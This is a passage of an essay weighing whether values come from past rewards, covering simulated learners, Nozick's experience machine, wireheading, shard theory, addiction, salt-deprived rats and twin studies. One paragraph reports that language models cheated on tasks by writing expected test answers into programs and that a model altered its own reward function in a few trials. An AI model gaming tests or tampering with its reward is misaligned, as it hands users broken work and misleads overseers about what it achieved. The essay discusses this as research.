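The internal reward also helped in unfamiliar surroundings. When learners trained with one obstacle and then faced five, those that went on learning from the internal reward did better than those that stopped learning when the caregiver left (p < 0.05), and about as well as learners that still had the caregiver (p = 0.32). Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that this is because recognising a good outcome in a new place is easier than knowing the whole series of actions that leads to it. This matters for values because the woman has to recognise an unfair promotion before she can work out what to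 do about it.

In another version, a boulder blocked a second player's path to the green square, and the caregiver rewarded the learner only when that player reached the square. The learner continued to move boulders out of the other player's way after the caregiver had left. This apparent helpfulness depended on what the caregiver had rewarded. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a human parent would more naturally praise the child for moving the boulder, and that their learner would then have concluded that moving boulders was the goal. The learner cannot tell whether a caregiver approves of something as an end or as a means.

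Too little training caused a different failure. When the network had seen only a twelfth of the usual data, the learner collected more and more internal reward while reaching the square less often. In one example, it moved in loops that the network wrongly rated as good. A child praised only a few times might similarly keep handing over a toy and taking it back.

The model shows that an internal reward can prevent extinction, but this result depends partly on the assumption that the learner knows whether the caregiver is present and switches to the internal reward only when the caregiver is absent. If the caregiver stayed and said nothing, P would be 1 and Rₛ would be 0, so the trip would be worth −0.18 and the learner would give up. Real children may also respond differently to a caregiver's absence than to her silence. A girl whose mother has left the room can still assume that her mother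 would approve, but this is harder to believe if her mother is watching and looks bored.

### Out of date, or valued for its own sake?

A person values something as an end if she would still value it after thoroughly learning that it no longer led to anything else she values. How long the value lasts does not show whether it is an end. Someone can play chess for its own sake and tire of it in a year. Someone else can keep a coffee grinder for twenty years only as a means, because she wrongly expects her doctor to let her drink coffee again.

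The experiments with spoiled food remove the original reward but do not give the animal a chance to learn that the cue has become useless. A better experiment would do both. In the imaginary village described earlier, where adults praise children for leaving things ready for the next person, the researchers could end the praise in three ways. Some children would stay away from the village for a few months. Others would keep playing there without the adult who used to praise them, and the rest would keep playing while that adult watched and said nothing. Finally, all the children would meet a situation in which following the custom required an action they had never performed. The possible explanations make different predictions:

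| | Children stay away | They play, adult absent | They play, adult silent | New action needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date forecast | Value lasts | Value fades | Value fades | Chosen only if the forecast has not faded |
| Habit | Behaviour lasts for a time | Behaviour lasts for a time | Behaviour lasts for a time | Not chosen |
| Internal model of praise | Value lasts | Value lasts | Value fades | Chosen, unless the adult is there and silent |
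| Valued for its own sake | Value lasts | Value lasts | Value lasts | Chosen |

The researchers would need to stop the children from praising each other, since imitation and approval among friends could keep the custom going in every group. They would also need to make sure the silent adult did not seem to disapprove, because disapproval would be a punishment, not just the absence of a reward.

The woman at the office is like the children who play without the adult. Her twenty years without reward are evidence that she isn't acting on an outdated expectation of one, unless what she learned at work didn't change what she had learned at home. Habit might explain why she speaks up, but not why she is angry. An internal model of her parents' praise would explain both, and so would valuing fairness for its own sake. To tell these two explanations apart, we would need to know whether she would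 still be angry if her parents were in the room and clearly didn't care who got the job.

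## If reward shapes values, why do people not simply want reward?

Praise taught the girl because it set off a reward signal in her brain. Suppose she could set off the same signal as an adult by pressing a button. If reward made her care about fairness, it seems she should care about the button at least as much, since it gives the reward without any quarrel over a promotion. Yet many people say they would refuse such a button if it meant giving up their friends and their work. This looks like a serious objection to any reward-based account of value.

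In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that turned on the current. When the electrode was in certain places, rats pressed the lever until they were exhausted and ignored food. AI researchers now use "wireheading" to mean an agent stimulating its own reward system instead of pursuing whatever used to bring the reward.

### The experience machine

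No experiment has offered people a lifetime of such stimulation, so most of the evidence comes from a thought experiment that Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 and revised in 1989. In the later version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, a machine can give a person any experience she wants, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back. She would stay in it for the rest of her life and would not remember having entered it. Everyone else could use a machine too, so nobody would need her to stay outside.

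Philosophers mainly use the experience machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. But it also bears on what people want, because if they turn down a much more pleasant life, pleasure cannot be the only thing they care about. The machine is a less direct test of whether they want reward in the neuroscientific sense, because dopamine and pleasure don't always occur together.

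Most people turn down Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's 1974 version to students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger arrives one Saturday morning, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. In one version, students learned that their real selves were in a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of 24 chose reality. This 13% is often cited as the main result, but the prison is a good reason to stay in the machine whatever one thinks of reality. In a more neutral version, where real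 life was just unlike the life they knew, 59% stayed in the machine. Basil Smith later ran a similar test on a broader sample, and 71% stayed.

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to remain as they are. People want to stay where they are, whether they think they live in reality or imagine that they live in a machine. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation, adds risk aversion, and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them.

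Weijers tried to measure how much status quo bias matters by changing Nozick's scenario in stages. Removing distractions, such as worries about whether the machine works, raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Asking what a stranger should do, rather than the participants themselves, added 12 more. Saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine added another 12, so that a small majority, about 55%, favoured the machine. This last change is the clearest measure of the bias, though choosing for a stranger may also reduce it. These figures suggest that the bias explains part of the refusal, but a large minority still chose reality.

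### Friends or the status quo?

Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the experience machine. But leaving a familiar life usually means leaving the people in it, and he later suspected that much of the apparent bias was a wish to keep existing relationships. He tested this in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) on American adults recruited online. He told 140 of them that the machine would give them enhanced imitations of their favourite people but no contact with anyone real, and 42% thought they should accept. Among another 101, who were also told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could not be reached, 68% thought they should.

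In the second case, people lose their friends whether they accept or not. The machine would already have been the better choice in the first case if they wanted only pleasure, and losing their friends should have made little difference if they cared about reality above everything else. The result suggests that many of them cared about particular people. A hedonist could argue instead that reality without friends would be lonely and therefore much less pleasant. The experiment cannot exclude this, because Weijers did not ask participants how pleasant they expected each life to be.

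The concept account can also explain why people refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it. If values come from past rewards, people should be attached to whatever has rewarded them, and someone who had made all their friends inside a machine would be attached to those friends. What De Brigard calls a bias may then partly result from how values form. But a simple reluctance to change would produce the same pattern, and the participants had only a few minutes to imagine a different past.

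Another experiment is more like the button. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes life feel much better without changing how a person perceives the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill. Someone who takes the pill keeps her friends and her work, so she can gain pleasure without losing much else she values. The 47% who refused may have wanted their feelings to fit their circumstances.

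### What the reward taught

Sotala's definition offers an answer to the objection. The rewards in a friendship come during conversations, shared meals and jokes. Friendship is the concept that abstracts over those occasions, and affect attaches to it. The button shares only the reward with those occasions, so it does not fall under the concept, even if it produces a stronger signal than any friend could.

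Matthew Silverstein defended hedonism in 2000 with a similar premise. He argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality, so refusing the machine does not show that anything except pleasure matters. The reply in the encyclopedia is that people who knowingly choose the less pleasant life seem to be counterexamples to the view that everyone pursues only pleasure. Both points can be correct, because pleasure can produce desires for things other than pleasure.

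Alex Turner, an AI researcher, developed this distinction for learning systems in general. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of going for pizza with friends after work. Tasting the pizza triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as the thought that it would be fun to see friends or that the pizza shop is nearby. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the person was having them. Someone who goes out thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be may gradually come to care about reward, but most people are thinking about pizza and friends.

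Turner later limited the argument to a family of methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly. One of these is REINFORCE, and a simple version shows what he means. Let h be the strength of the girl's tendency to share, and let the probability that she shares be

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−h))

If h is 0, she shares half the time. When she shares and receives a reward r, the tendency changes:

h ← h + α × r × (1 − p)

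If praise is worth 10 and the learning rate α is 0.1, h rises to 0.5 and the probability of sharing rises from 0.5 to 0.62. After she shares and is praised again, the probability is 0.71. The reward affects her later choices by changing h, but h is not a forecast of reward, and she does not need to expect praise to share. In this version, a reward of 0 leaves h unchanged, so she would go on sharing after the praise ended. Practical versions usually subtract the reward the agent has come to expect from the reward it receives, so sharing without praise would weaken the tendency, at least at first.

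Some learning methods are guaranteed, with enough learning, to lead an agent to the greatest available reward. They pass value back from one situation to the next, as in the girl's two afternoons. If cocaine on the other side of the world brought enough reward, the agent would eventually travel there to take it. Turner argues that the guarantee requires the agent to learn about every situation, and that an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon die. A person who has never pressed the button has had no reward from pressing it, so nothing has strengthened the tendency to press.

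Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for agents that get reward, it selects for agents that want reward. Suppose an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then favours wanting the goal or wanting red things just as much as wanting reward. In a real example, natural selection favoured organisms that left many descendants without making them care how many they had.

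This shows that wanting reward is not inevitable, but it could still be common. People can also learn that their pleasures have a common cause and plan to get more of that cause, which the formula for h leaves out. Turner himself thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Perhaps people want pizza mainly for the pleasure but want friends for other reasons too. If so, the concept account has to explain why the same kind of learning makes friends an end but leaves pizza mostly a means to pleasure.

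De Font-Reaulx suggests instead that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable to a person, not the thing she is trying to obtain. Pressing the button would then be like warming a thermometer with one's hand to heat the room. On this view, people can also revise their values by inference. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less before taking a bite.

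Turner's claim also covered trained machines. In 2025, language models often cheated on tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of making the program work. On his website TurnTrout, Turner argues that these models exploit badly specified tasks, which differs from caring about the reward signal itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which, by his count, a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. However, he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models are trained on text about reward before they are trained with rewards, whereas people care about their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. He also accepts that researchers cannot yet reliably tell why a model acted as it did. Models that cheat in this way respond to how they are graded, so for them the claim holds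 only in its narrow sense.

### Shard theory

In 2022, Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student, turned these ideas into a theory of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their proposal that values are influences on decisions, formed by rewards and activated in particular contexts. Turner and Pope call these influences shards.

Their main example is a baby learning to get juice:

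1. The baby happens to grasp a pouch of juice and drink from it. The sugar sets off an inborn reward, which strengthens whatever led to it, including the tendency to grasp a pouch that is in front of her.
2. On another day the pouch is behind her. She turns round, sees it, grasps it and drinks. The reward now strengthens turning round as well, because it brought her to a situation she already knew how to handle.
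3. As she learns how the world works, she begins to predict where juice will be, and can make plans to reach a pouch that she cannot see.

The result is a juice shard. It becomes active when juice is nearby or on her mind, and it makes her more likely to choose plans that she expects to end with juice. Several shards can be active together and jointly influence a plan, which Pope and Turner compare to bidding. A friendship shard forms in the same way. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that preceded it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke.

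Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, explains why such a process would produce many values instead of one. The inborn reward system can detect sweetness but not something as complicated as a lollipop in a shop. It might therefore strengthen everything new the brain had been doing in the last half minute or so. Anything that regularly helps bring about reward would gain some influence, while random movements would mostly fade because they seldom help. Udell offers the half-minute rule only as a guess. The theory also assumes that most of the cortex starts out with no particular content, which critics consider hard to reconcile with the heritability of many psychological traits.

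### Are shards the same as concepts?

Shards and Sotala's concepts both form from past rewards, and neither is directed at reward. They differ in that a concept represents something, while a shard is a tendency to act. A person can think about fairness when there is nothing to decide and still feel that it is important. In Sotala's account, the affect attached to the concept explains this feeling. Shard theory covers feelings much less.

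The theories also seem to differ on how far a value spreads. If the woman has a fairness concept, it should apply wherever she recognises unfairness, including in a queue, whereas a fairness shard that formed in the playroom might activate only in situations that resemble the playroom. The difference is smaller in practice because shards depend on concepts. Udell notes that a shard can respond only to things the brain represents, and Turner thinks that learning usually follows the concepts a learner already has. For example, he suggests that someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. A shard could therefore be what turns a concept into action. Neither theory is precise about which situations activate a given value, so it would be hard to design an experiment to decide between them.

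### Refusing in advance

Shard theory adds an explanation of why someone would refuse the button even if she knew exactly what it did. In Udell's example, people can predict that heroin would give them a craving so powerful that they would neglect everything else they care about. They judge this future by their present values and decide not to take the drug. Similarly, a student who dislikes her selfish streak may turn down a prestigious law school because she expects it to make her more selfish, even though the salary she could earn afterward would help her achieve her other goals.

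Pope makes the stronger suggestion in *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* (2022) that people dislike the idea of wireheading because the brain circuits behind their values tend to preserve themselves. The brain gradually prunes circuits that it doesn't use, so a circuit should last longer if it leads a person into situations where the brain will use it again. After years of pruning, most surviving circuits should have some tendency to preserve themselves, including the circuits behind a person's values, which wireheading would make useless. Pope also uses this argument to explain why values become harder to change with age, since older values already control most of the decisions that a new one might affect.

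A simpler explanation, raised in reply to Pope, is that wireheading leaves a person helpless, so avoiding it may bring more pleasure in the long run. Pope answered that a machine reliably guaranteeing a great deal of future pleasure still seems unappealing. But his own proposal has trouble explaining why people would reject Nozick's machine. A person inside it would have the experience of talking to friends, falling in love and admiring sunsets, so the brain circuits involved would get as much use as ever. Pruning might explain an aversion to an electrode that replaced all other activity, but not an aversion to a perfect imitation of ordinary life. Udell's explanation does better, because someone who cares about her actual friends can foresee that she would be leaving them.

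### Values that come from reflection

Many values do not look like tendencies that switch on in certain contexts. Someone may read an argument about the treatment of animals, think about it for a month, and give up meat everywhere, even at her grandmother's house, where she has always associated eating meat with affection. She follows the rule she chose even where her past rewards favour eating meat. Critics of shard theory conclude that people choose some of their goals by deliberate reasoning, which can override habits and redirect attention.

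Udell replies that reflection is a search for a rule that satisfies all of a person's stronger values in the situations where each applies. Moral philosophers do something similar when they test a principle against intuitions about cases. Pope describes how someone who already believes that stealing is wrong might respond to utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most happiness. That person could reject it, use it only for questions such as which charity to support, or adopt a version that includes a rule against stealing.

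This explains why people compromise between their values, but it is less helpful when someone gives up an old intuition for a new principle. Udell also admits that the theory has no good explanation of how people get better at learning from their mistakes. An adult can realise years later that she treated a friend badly, and change, although nothing rewarded or punished her when she realised it. He thought the theory as a whole was probably wrong.

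In the discussion where Pope made his suggestion, one contributor, drawing partly on Sotala's work, describes how a goal can become independent of the needs that first made it attractive. A person may adopt a goal because it makes her feel useful, come to see it as part of who she is, and keep pursuing it even when it no longer makes her feel useful. Reward still matters at the beginning, because people are less likely to commit to an identity that immediately makes them miserable. But her later commitment depends on how she thinks of herself, and neither shards nor concepts with affect yet explain how that works.

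### Addiction

Addiction is the clearest evidence that reward can take over a person's life. The learning that builds a friendship shard should also build a drug shard, and a drug can produce a stronger signal than a friend's smile. Udell describes a drinker whose other values keep him away from bars until something reminds him of alcohol and he binges. Turner advises keeping cocaine away from children until they can understand addiction, and so concedes that their values would not protect them if they tried it first.

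Even so, an addict need not value reward as such. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button for what they took to be salt water were drawn to it without caring about it. Because Sotala bases values on liking rather than wanting, such cravings don't count as values. But addiction does limit the reply to the original objection. Reward history may explain why the woman would refuse the button today, but if someone pressed it for her every day for a month, her reward history would then give her a strong urge to press it herself.

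## Are there values with no history of reward behind them?

Sotala defines a value as an abstraction over situations in which a person has already received rewards. This implies that people don't value things that have never rewarded them, let alone things that have only been unpleasant. Yet rats can suddenly want a taste that has always disgusted them, and people can give up a food they enjoy because of an argument.

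### A disgusting taste becomes attractive

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the cage wall. One lever appeared with a sound just before a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared.

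After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the body react as if it badly needs salt. None of the rats had been in this state before. The next day, the levers appeared without salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time they saw it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. More than 80% of the rats also made the faces that rats make at pleasant tastes. When their salt balance had returned to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

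The simple learning rule cannot produce this change. If the estimate for the salt lever is −10 after training, it is still −10 when the lever first appears on the test day, because the rat has received nothing new. If the lever keeps appearing without salt, the estimate rises towards 0 but never becomes positive.

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, therefore add a factor κ for the animal's bodily state. For most appetites, they multiply the learned reward by κ, so that food attracts a hungry animal more than a full one. Multiplying doesn't work for salt because κ is always positive, and a negative number times a positive one is still negative. In this case they add its logarithm instead:

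Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here Ṽ(s) is how attractive the cue is now. If the animal's state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. In the simulation, a cue for intense salt ends up with a value of −1.3. Raising this to +1.3 would take a log κ of 2.6, or a κ of about 13.5.

The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why it affected only the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge propose that the rats remembered which taste the lever predicted, and that their brains evaluated that taste according to what their bodies now needed.

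Sotala cites an earlier experiment by Amy Tindell, Berridge and others as evidence that affect changes with an animal's needs. They recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in reward. As Bownds (2009) summarises the result in *"Wanting" what was never "liked"*, the neurons fired at a cue for sugar, but began firing at a cue for intense salt only when the rats became short of salt for the first time.

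It is good evidence for that, but it also counts against "previously received rewards". A rat that has eaten both when hungry and when full can learn that food is worth more when it is hungry. These rats had never been short of salt, so they had no rewards from which to learn what strong salt would be worth to them.

One reply is that the rats had probably enjoyed weaker salt before. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* (Greenwood et al., 2014) reports that rats drank more of a mild salt solution than of plain water, but avoided a 2% solution. Ordinary rat food may also taste slightly salty. This weakens the counterexample, but the rats already had any such experience when the lever repelled them, so it can't by itself explain why their response to the lever changed overnight.

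Salt may also be a special case. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt is the only food known to be either rewarding or punishing depending on what the body needs. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* treats the difference between salt and other foods as one of degree, since overeating can make any food unpleasant.

A better reply is that the lever was never a value in Sotala's sense. It attracted the rats only while they needed salt, so they did not value it for its own sake. But if he then uses the same kind of experiment as evidence about how values work, he has to explain why only part of the result applies to values.

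### When animals have to taste first

Other experiments fit the reward-history account much better. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine describe rats that learned, while hungry, to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices, so that neither delivered anything. Sugar water would now have been more useful than dry food, but the rats did not press the lever any more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did prefer the lever. Psychologists call this incentive learning, meaning that an animal has to experience a reward in a particular state before that state will make it work harder for the reward.

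Rats did, however, work for very dilute sugar water when thirsty, even though they had never tasted it in that state. This may be because it tasted like plain water, which they had often drunk when thirsty.

Robinson and Berridge think the salt rats needed no such experience because they were reacting to a cue, not choosing an action based on how good its result had been. Timing may also matter, since the salt arrived the instant the lever withdrew, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In one of Balleine's experiments, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever for food when they were full, but mostly didn't open the flap to get it.

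Dickinson noticed something similar in himself on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening, and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put the watermelon in his mouth.

If bodily states directly change only how animals respond to things that are about to happen, the salt experiments are less relevant to human values. Friendship and fairness usually involve consequences hours or years away, and people may have to learn from experience how much they care about those. But this argument extrapolates a long way from rats, and people can imagine a distant event vividly enough to feel something about it.

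### The cloth mother

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Harry Harlow separated newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave each monkey two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. For half of the monkeys, only the wire mother provided milk. These monkeys went to the wire mother to feed but spent far more time clinging to the cloth mother, and ran to it when something frightened them.

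Many psychologists had thought that infants love their mothers because mothers bring food, which would make a mother a conditioned reinforcer. Harlow's result is strong evidence against that theory but only weak evidence against Sotala's. Soft contact can be as much an inborn reward as milk, and the monkeys had received many hours of it before anyone tested whom they would run to. They therefore had a history of reward with the cloth mother, through contact instead of food.

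### Brothers, sisters and playmates

The aversion to sex with siblings is harder to explain this way. The Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that growing up together produces it. If so, unrelated children who are raised together should also develop the aversion.

Israeli kibbutzim, where children of the same age used to live in communal houses, provided a test. Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages among people who had grown up in kibbutzim and found almost none between members of the same childhood group. This evidence is indirect, because people can avoid marrying each other without feeling disgust. Some adults raised in kibbutzim also recalled being attracted to their peers.

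If Westermarck was right, siblings' sexual aversion to each other comes from growing up together, without any punishment. Siblings who have played together and comforted each other for years have mostly rewarded each other, so an account based on those rewards would predict that they find each other more attractive. Living together seems instead to change what a person finds disgusting.

Sotala's appeal to the Westermarck effect fits his definition only if the disgust someone feels when she imagines sex with her brother counts as a punishment she has received. It could count as one, because disgust is unpleasant whether or not its object is real. But then the "situations" in the definition would have to include imagined ones.

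The Westermarck effect fits the concept part of his account better than the reward part. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported in 2003 that people who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex judged sex between other siblings more harshly. One would expect this if a personal aversion became attached to a general concept and then affected judgments about strangers. The effect may therefore be evidence that value spreads through concepts, even though reward history did not produce the original aversion.

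### Twins and the praise of parents

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes a broader objection to shard theory in *The heritability of human values*. He argues that the theory treats the newborn mind too much like a blank slate, because genetic differences explain many differences in people's values. The objection also applies to Sotala if he traces those differences to upbringing.

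Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins' scores on a political questionnaire correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.25. In the simplest calculation,

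heritability = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40

effect of the shared family = 2 × 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05

The remaining 0.55 comes from chance, measurement error and experiences the twins do not share. The calculation assumes that families treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins, at least in ways that affect their answers.

Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically had a negligible effect. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, and lists sensitivity to injustice, attitudes to dishonesty, and vegetarianism among other heritable traits.

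The small effect of the family is the main difficulty for the story about the girl and her toys. If her parents praised all their children for sharing, the praise was part of the children's shared environment. Studies like these suggest that it would explain little of why some adults care about fairness more than others.

Praise could explain why people in a society care about fairness at all. If every family praised sharing equally, praise would account for none of the differences between people, even if nobody would share without it. Twin studies usually compare people within one culture, so they can't detect an influence that everyone in that culture has received equally. Parents may also praise one child more than another, and twin studies would count this as part of the unshared environment.

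Genes can also work through reward. A child who inherits a strong response to other people's smiles will find the same praise more rewarding than a sibling without it, and a friendly child may receive more praise in the first place. This fits Sotala's view that people's values differ because different things reward them. It would also help explain another of Miller's points, that heritability often rises with age. For intelligence, he gives about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. Adults choose more of their own friends and activities than infants do, so their genes can have more influence on which rewards they receive. The developers of shard theory similarly said that their theory concerns how genes affect values, not how much.

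In the discussion of the essay, Sotala asked what readers should infer from heritability estimates beyond some genetic influence. Another commenter said that heritability could not support Miller's claims, but offered no better measure when Miller asked for one. The criticism is fair, because a heritability of 0.40 could reflect either an inborn concern for fairness or an inborn response to smiles that makes people learn to care about fairness.

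Whether an abstract value could be inborn depends partly on how the brain stores concepts. Shard theorists argue that genes cannot directly make people fear death, because each person learns the concept of death and it probably doesn't end up in a predictable place in the brain. Miller answers that evolution has produced hearts and spines without needing access to finished ones. Unlike a heart, though, a learned concept may not develop in the same place in everyone. A reply to *The heritability of human values* accepts that people might have a genetic disposition to fear death specifically, but suggests that it would have to work indirectly, probably through learning.

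### Play before it pays

To explain why children enjoy play, Sotala cites a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which animals practised opening boxes before the boxes contained any food. An animal rewarded only for eating would have had no reason to practise and would have had to learn the whole sequence after the food appeared.

The simulation explains how a taste for play could evolve. It also shows how an animal could have that taste without first being rewarded for playing, because the researchers built the taste into the reward function. Only what the animal went on to learn, such as how to open boxes, depended on past rewards. Sotala's definition can therefore explain why a particular child comes to love chess or climbing trees, but the general pleasure of exploring has to be there from the start.

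It is circular to say that play must be rewarding because children play. Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow, found evidence that avoids this problem. He put monkeys in a closed box with two doors of different colours. If a monkey pushed the right door, it could look out at the laboratory for a short time. The monkeys learned which colour to choose, although they never received any food for it. Their learning gave the researchers a reason to call the view a reward, independent of how much the monkeys liked looking around.

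### Giving up meat

Some people seem to acquire a value from an argument. For example, a woman might give up meat after reading about the treatment of animals, even though she had enjoyed meat all her life and nobody had rewarded her for refusing it.

Arguments can change what people eat as well as what they say. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 university students to classes on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. Among students whose campus purchases the researchers could follow, the share of purchased meals that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

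Sotala could say that the argument redirected feelings the students already had. Most of them had felt pain and had learned to dislike cruelty. The argument persuaded some of them that a chicken sandwich involved cruelty, so the sandwich began to feel bad too. He borrows a similar account of moral reasoning from Haidt, whose example is abortion. Abortion may feel wrong to someone while she thinks about the fetus and right while she thinks about the woman. She goes back and forth, building a case for each side, until one side feels right. Sotala adds that the losing intuitions may become weaker, so the order in which a person considers moral questions could affect the values she ends up with.

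Past rewards plausibly explain why people care about chickens, but they are a less plausible explanation when an argument leads someone to care about creatures she feels nothing for. She may conclude that prawns matter because she can find no relevant difference between prawns and chickens, even though she feels nothing when she imagines a prawn suffering. Perhaps she values consistency because teachers and parents praised her for it. But many people value consistency and still eat prawns, and her history does not obviously explain why she followed the principle when they did not.

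The classroom experiment can't settle this, because the researchers did not establish which part of the teaching changed the students' behaviour. Their behaviour may have changed more because the video upset them than because the article convinced them.

### How much can "reward" include?

Each counterexample has a reply, but most of the replies broaden the meaning of "reward". Some broadening is acceptable as long as possible findings could still count against the account.

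| What counts as reward | What it helps to explain | What would still count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Food, pain and anything paired with them | Money, some responses to praise | Love for a cloth mother who gives no milk |
| Also touch, exploration and other inborn rewards | Harlow's monkeys, play | Wanting something that has only ever been unpleasant |
| Also feelings about predicted or imagined outcomes | Salt-deprived rats, aversion to incest, some moral arguments | A new value in someone who had no relevant feelings beforehand |
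| Also the satisfaction of acting on a value | Any value at all | Nothing |

Adding touch and exploration changes the account little, because experimenters can check whether they are rewards by using them to teach an animal something unrelated. Adding imagined outcomes is a bigger change. It would mean dropping the words "previously received", since the salt rats responded to a taste that had not yet been good for them. The account would then claim that values come from applying an inborn but adjustable reward function to what a person has experienced or can imagine, which would make past rewards one source of values among others.

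The satisfaction of acting on a value should not count as a reward behind that value. Someone who cares about prawns presumably feels some satisfaction when she spares one, but she may feel it only because she already cares. If that feeling counts as the reward behind the value, every value has a reward behind it by definition. Sotala's framework comes close to allowing this because his list of rewards is open-ended and any concept can be a value.

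He could avoid the problem by naming the relevant rewards or feelings before looking at the values they are supposed to explain. In another experiment on meat, the researchers could measure how strongly students react to animal suffering, and how much inconsistency bothers them, a month before the class, and then give the students an article without pictures or a video. If the account is right, the article should mainly change students who already had one of these feelings. If it changed the others just as much and for just as long, reward history would not explain why they stopped eating meat.

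## Does reward explain valuing, or valuing explain reward?

Some rewards, such as the satisfaction of sparing a prawn, seem to depend on a value the person already has. A woman whose colleague was passed over for a promotion would be delighted if the colleague got it after all, but only if she already cared about fairness or her colleague. If most rewards are like this, an account that explains values by rewards has the order backwards.

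### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made a similar point in his eleventh sermon, published in 1726. He was arguing against psychological hedonism, the view that people want nothing for its own sake except their own pleasure. In the text that Project Canterbury reproduces, he says that nobody could get more delight "from eating food more than from swallowing a stone" without an appetite for one more than the other. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reconstructs the argument as a premise and a conclusion:

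1. Some things please us because we already wanted them, and could not please us otherwise.
2. Therefore we sometimes want the things themselves, as distinct from the pleasure they bring.

The premise covers only some pleasures, since a cool breeze or a colourful sunset can please someone who had no desire for it.

Sober (1992) objects that hedonism is a claim about why people want things, whereas Butler's premises cover only what they want. A hedonist says that people want food because they expect to enjoy it. The enjoyment comes after the desire, but the expectation of enjoyment can come before it, so Butler's premises are compatible with hedonism.

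The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap in 1751. He argued that if a kind deed pleases only people who want to do it, then nobody can expect pleasure from the deed until they want to do it. Tilley rejects this argument too, because people can expect a pleasure before the conditions for it are met. Someone who has just had lunch can look forward to enjoying dinner, although she will enjoy it only if she is hungry by then.

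According to Tilley, Butler's argument is still useful because it blocks an inference that many people find persuasive. They notice that getting what they want usually pleases them and conclude that they wanted the pleasure all along. The pleasure is no evidence of this if it came from fulfilling a desire for something else.

Sotala can accept all of this, because he explains values by rewards a person has already received, not by pleasures she expects. The woman's delight at the promotion can't have first made her care about fairness, but her parents' praise for sharing, long before that, could have. Butler's point then applies to the praise, because "Well done" mostly pleases a child who already wants her mother's approval. Sotala also has to explain where that want came from.

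### A picture that counts as success

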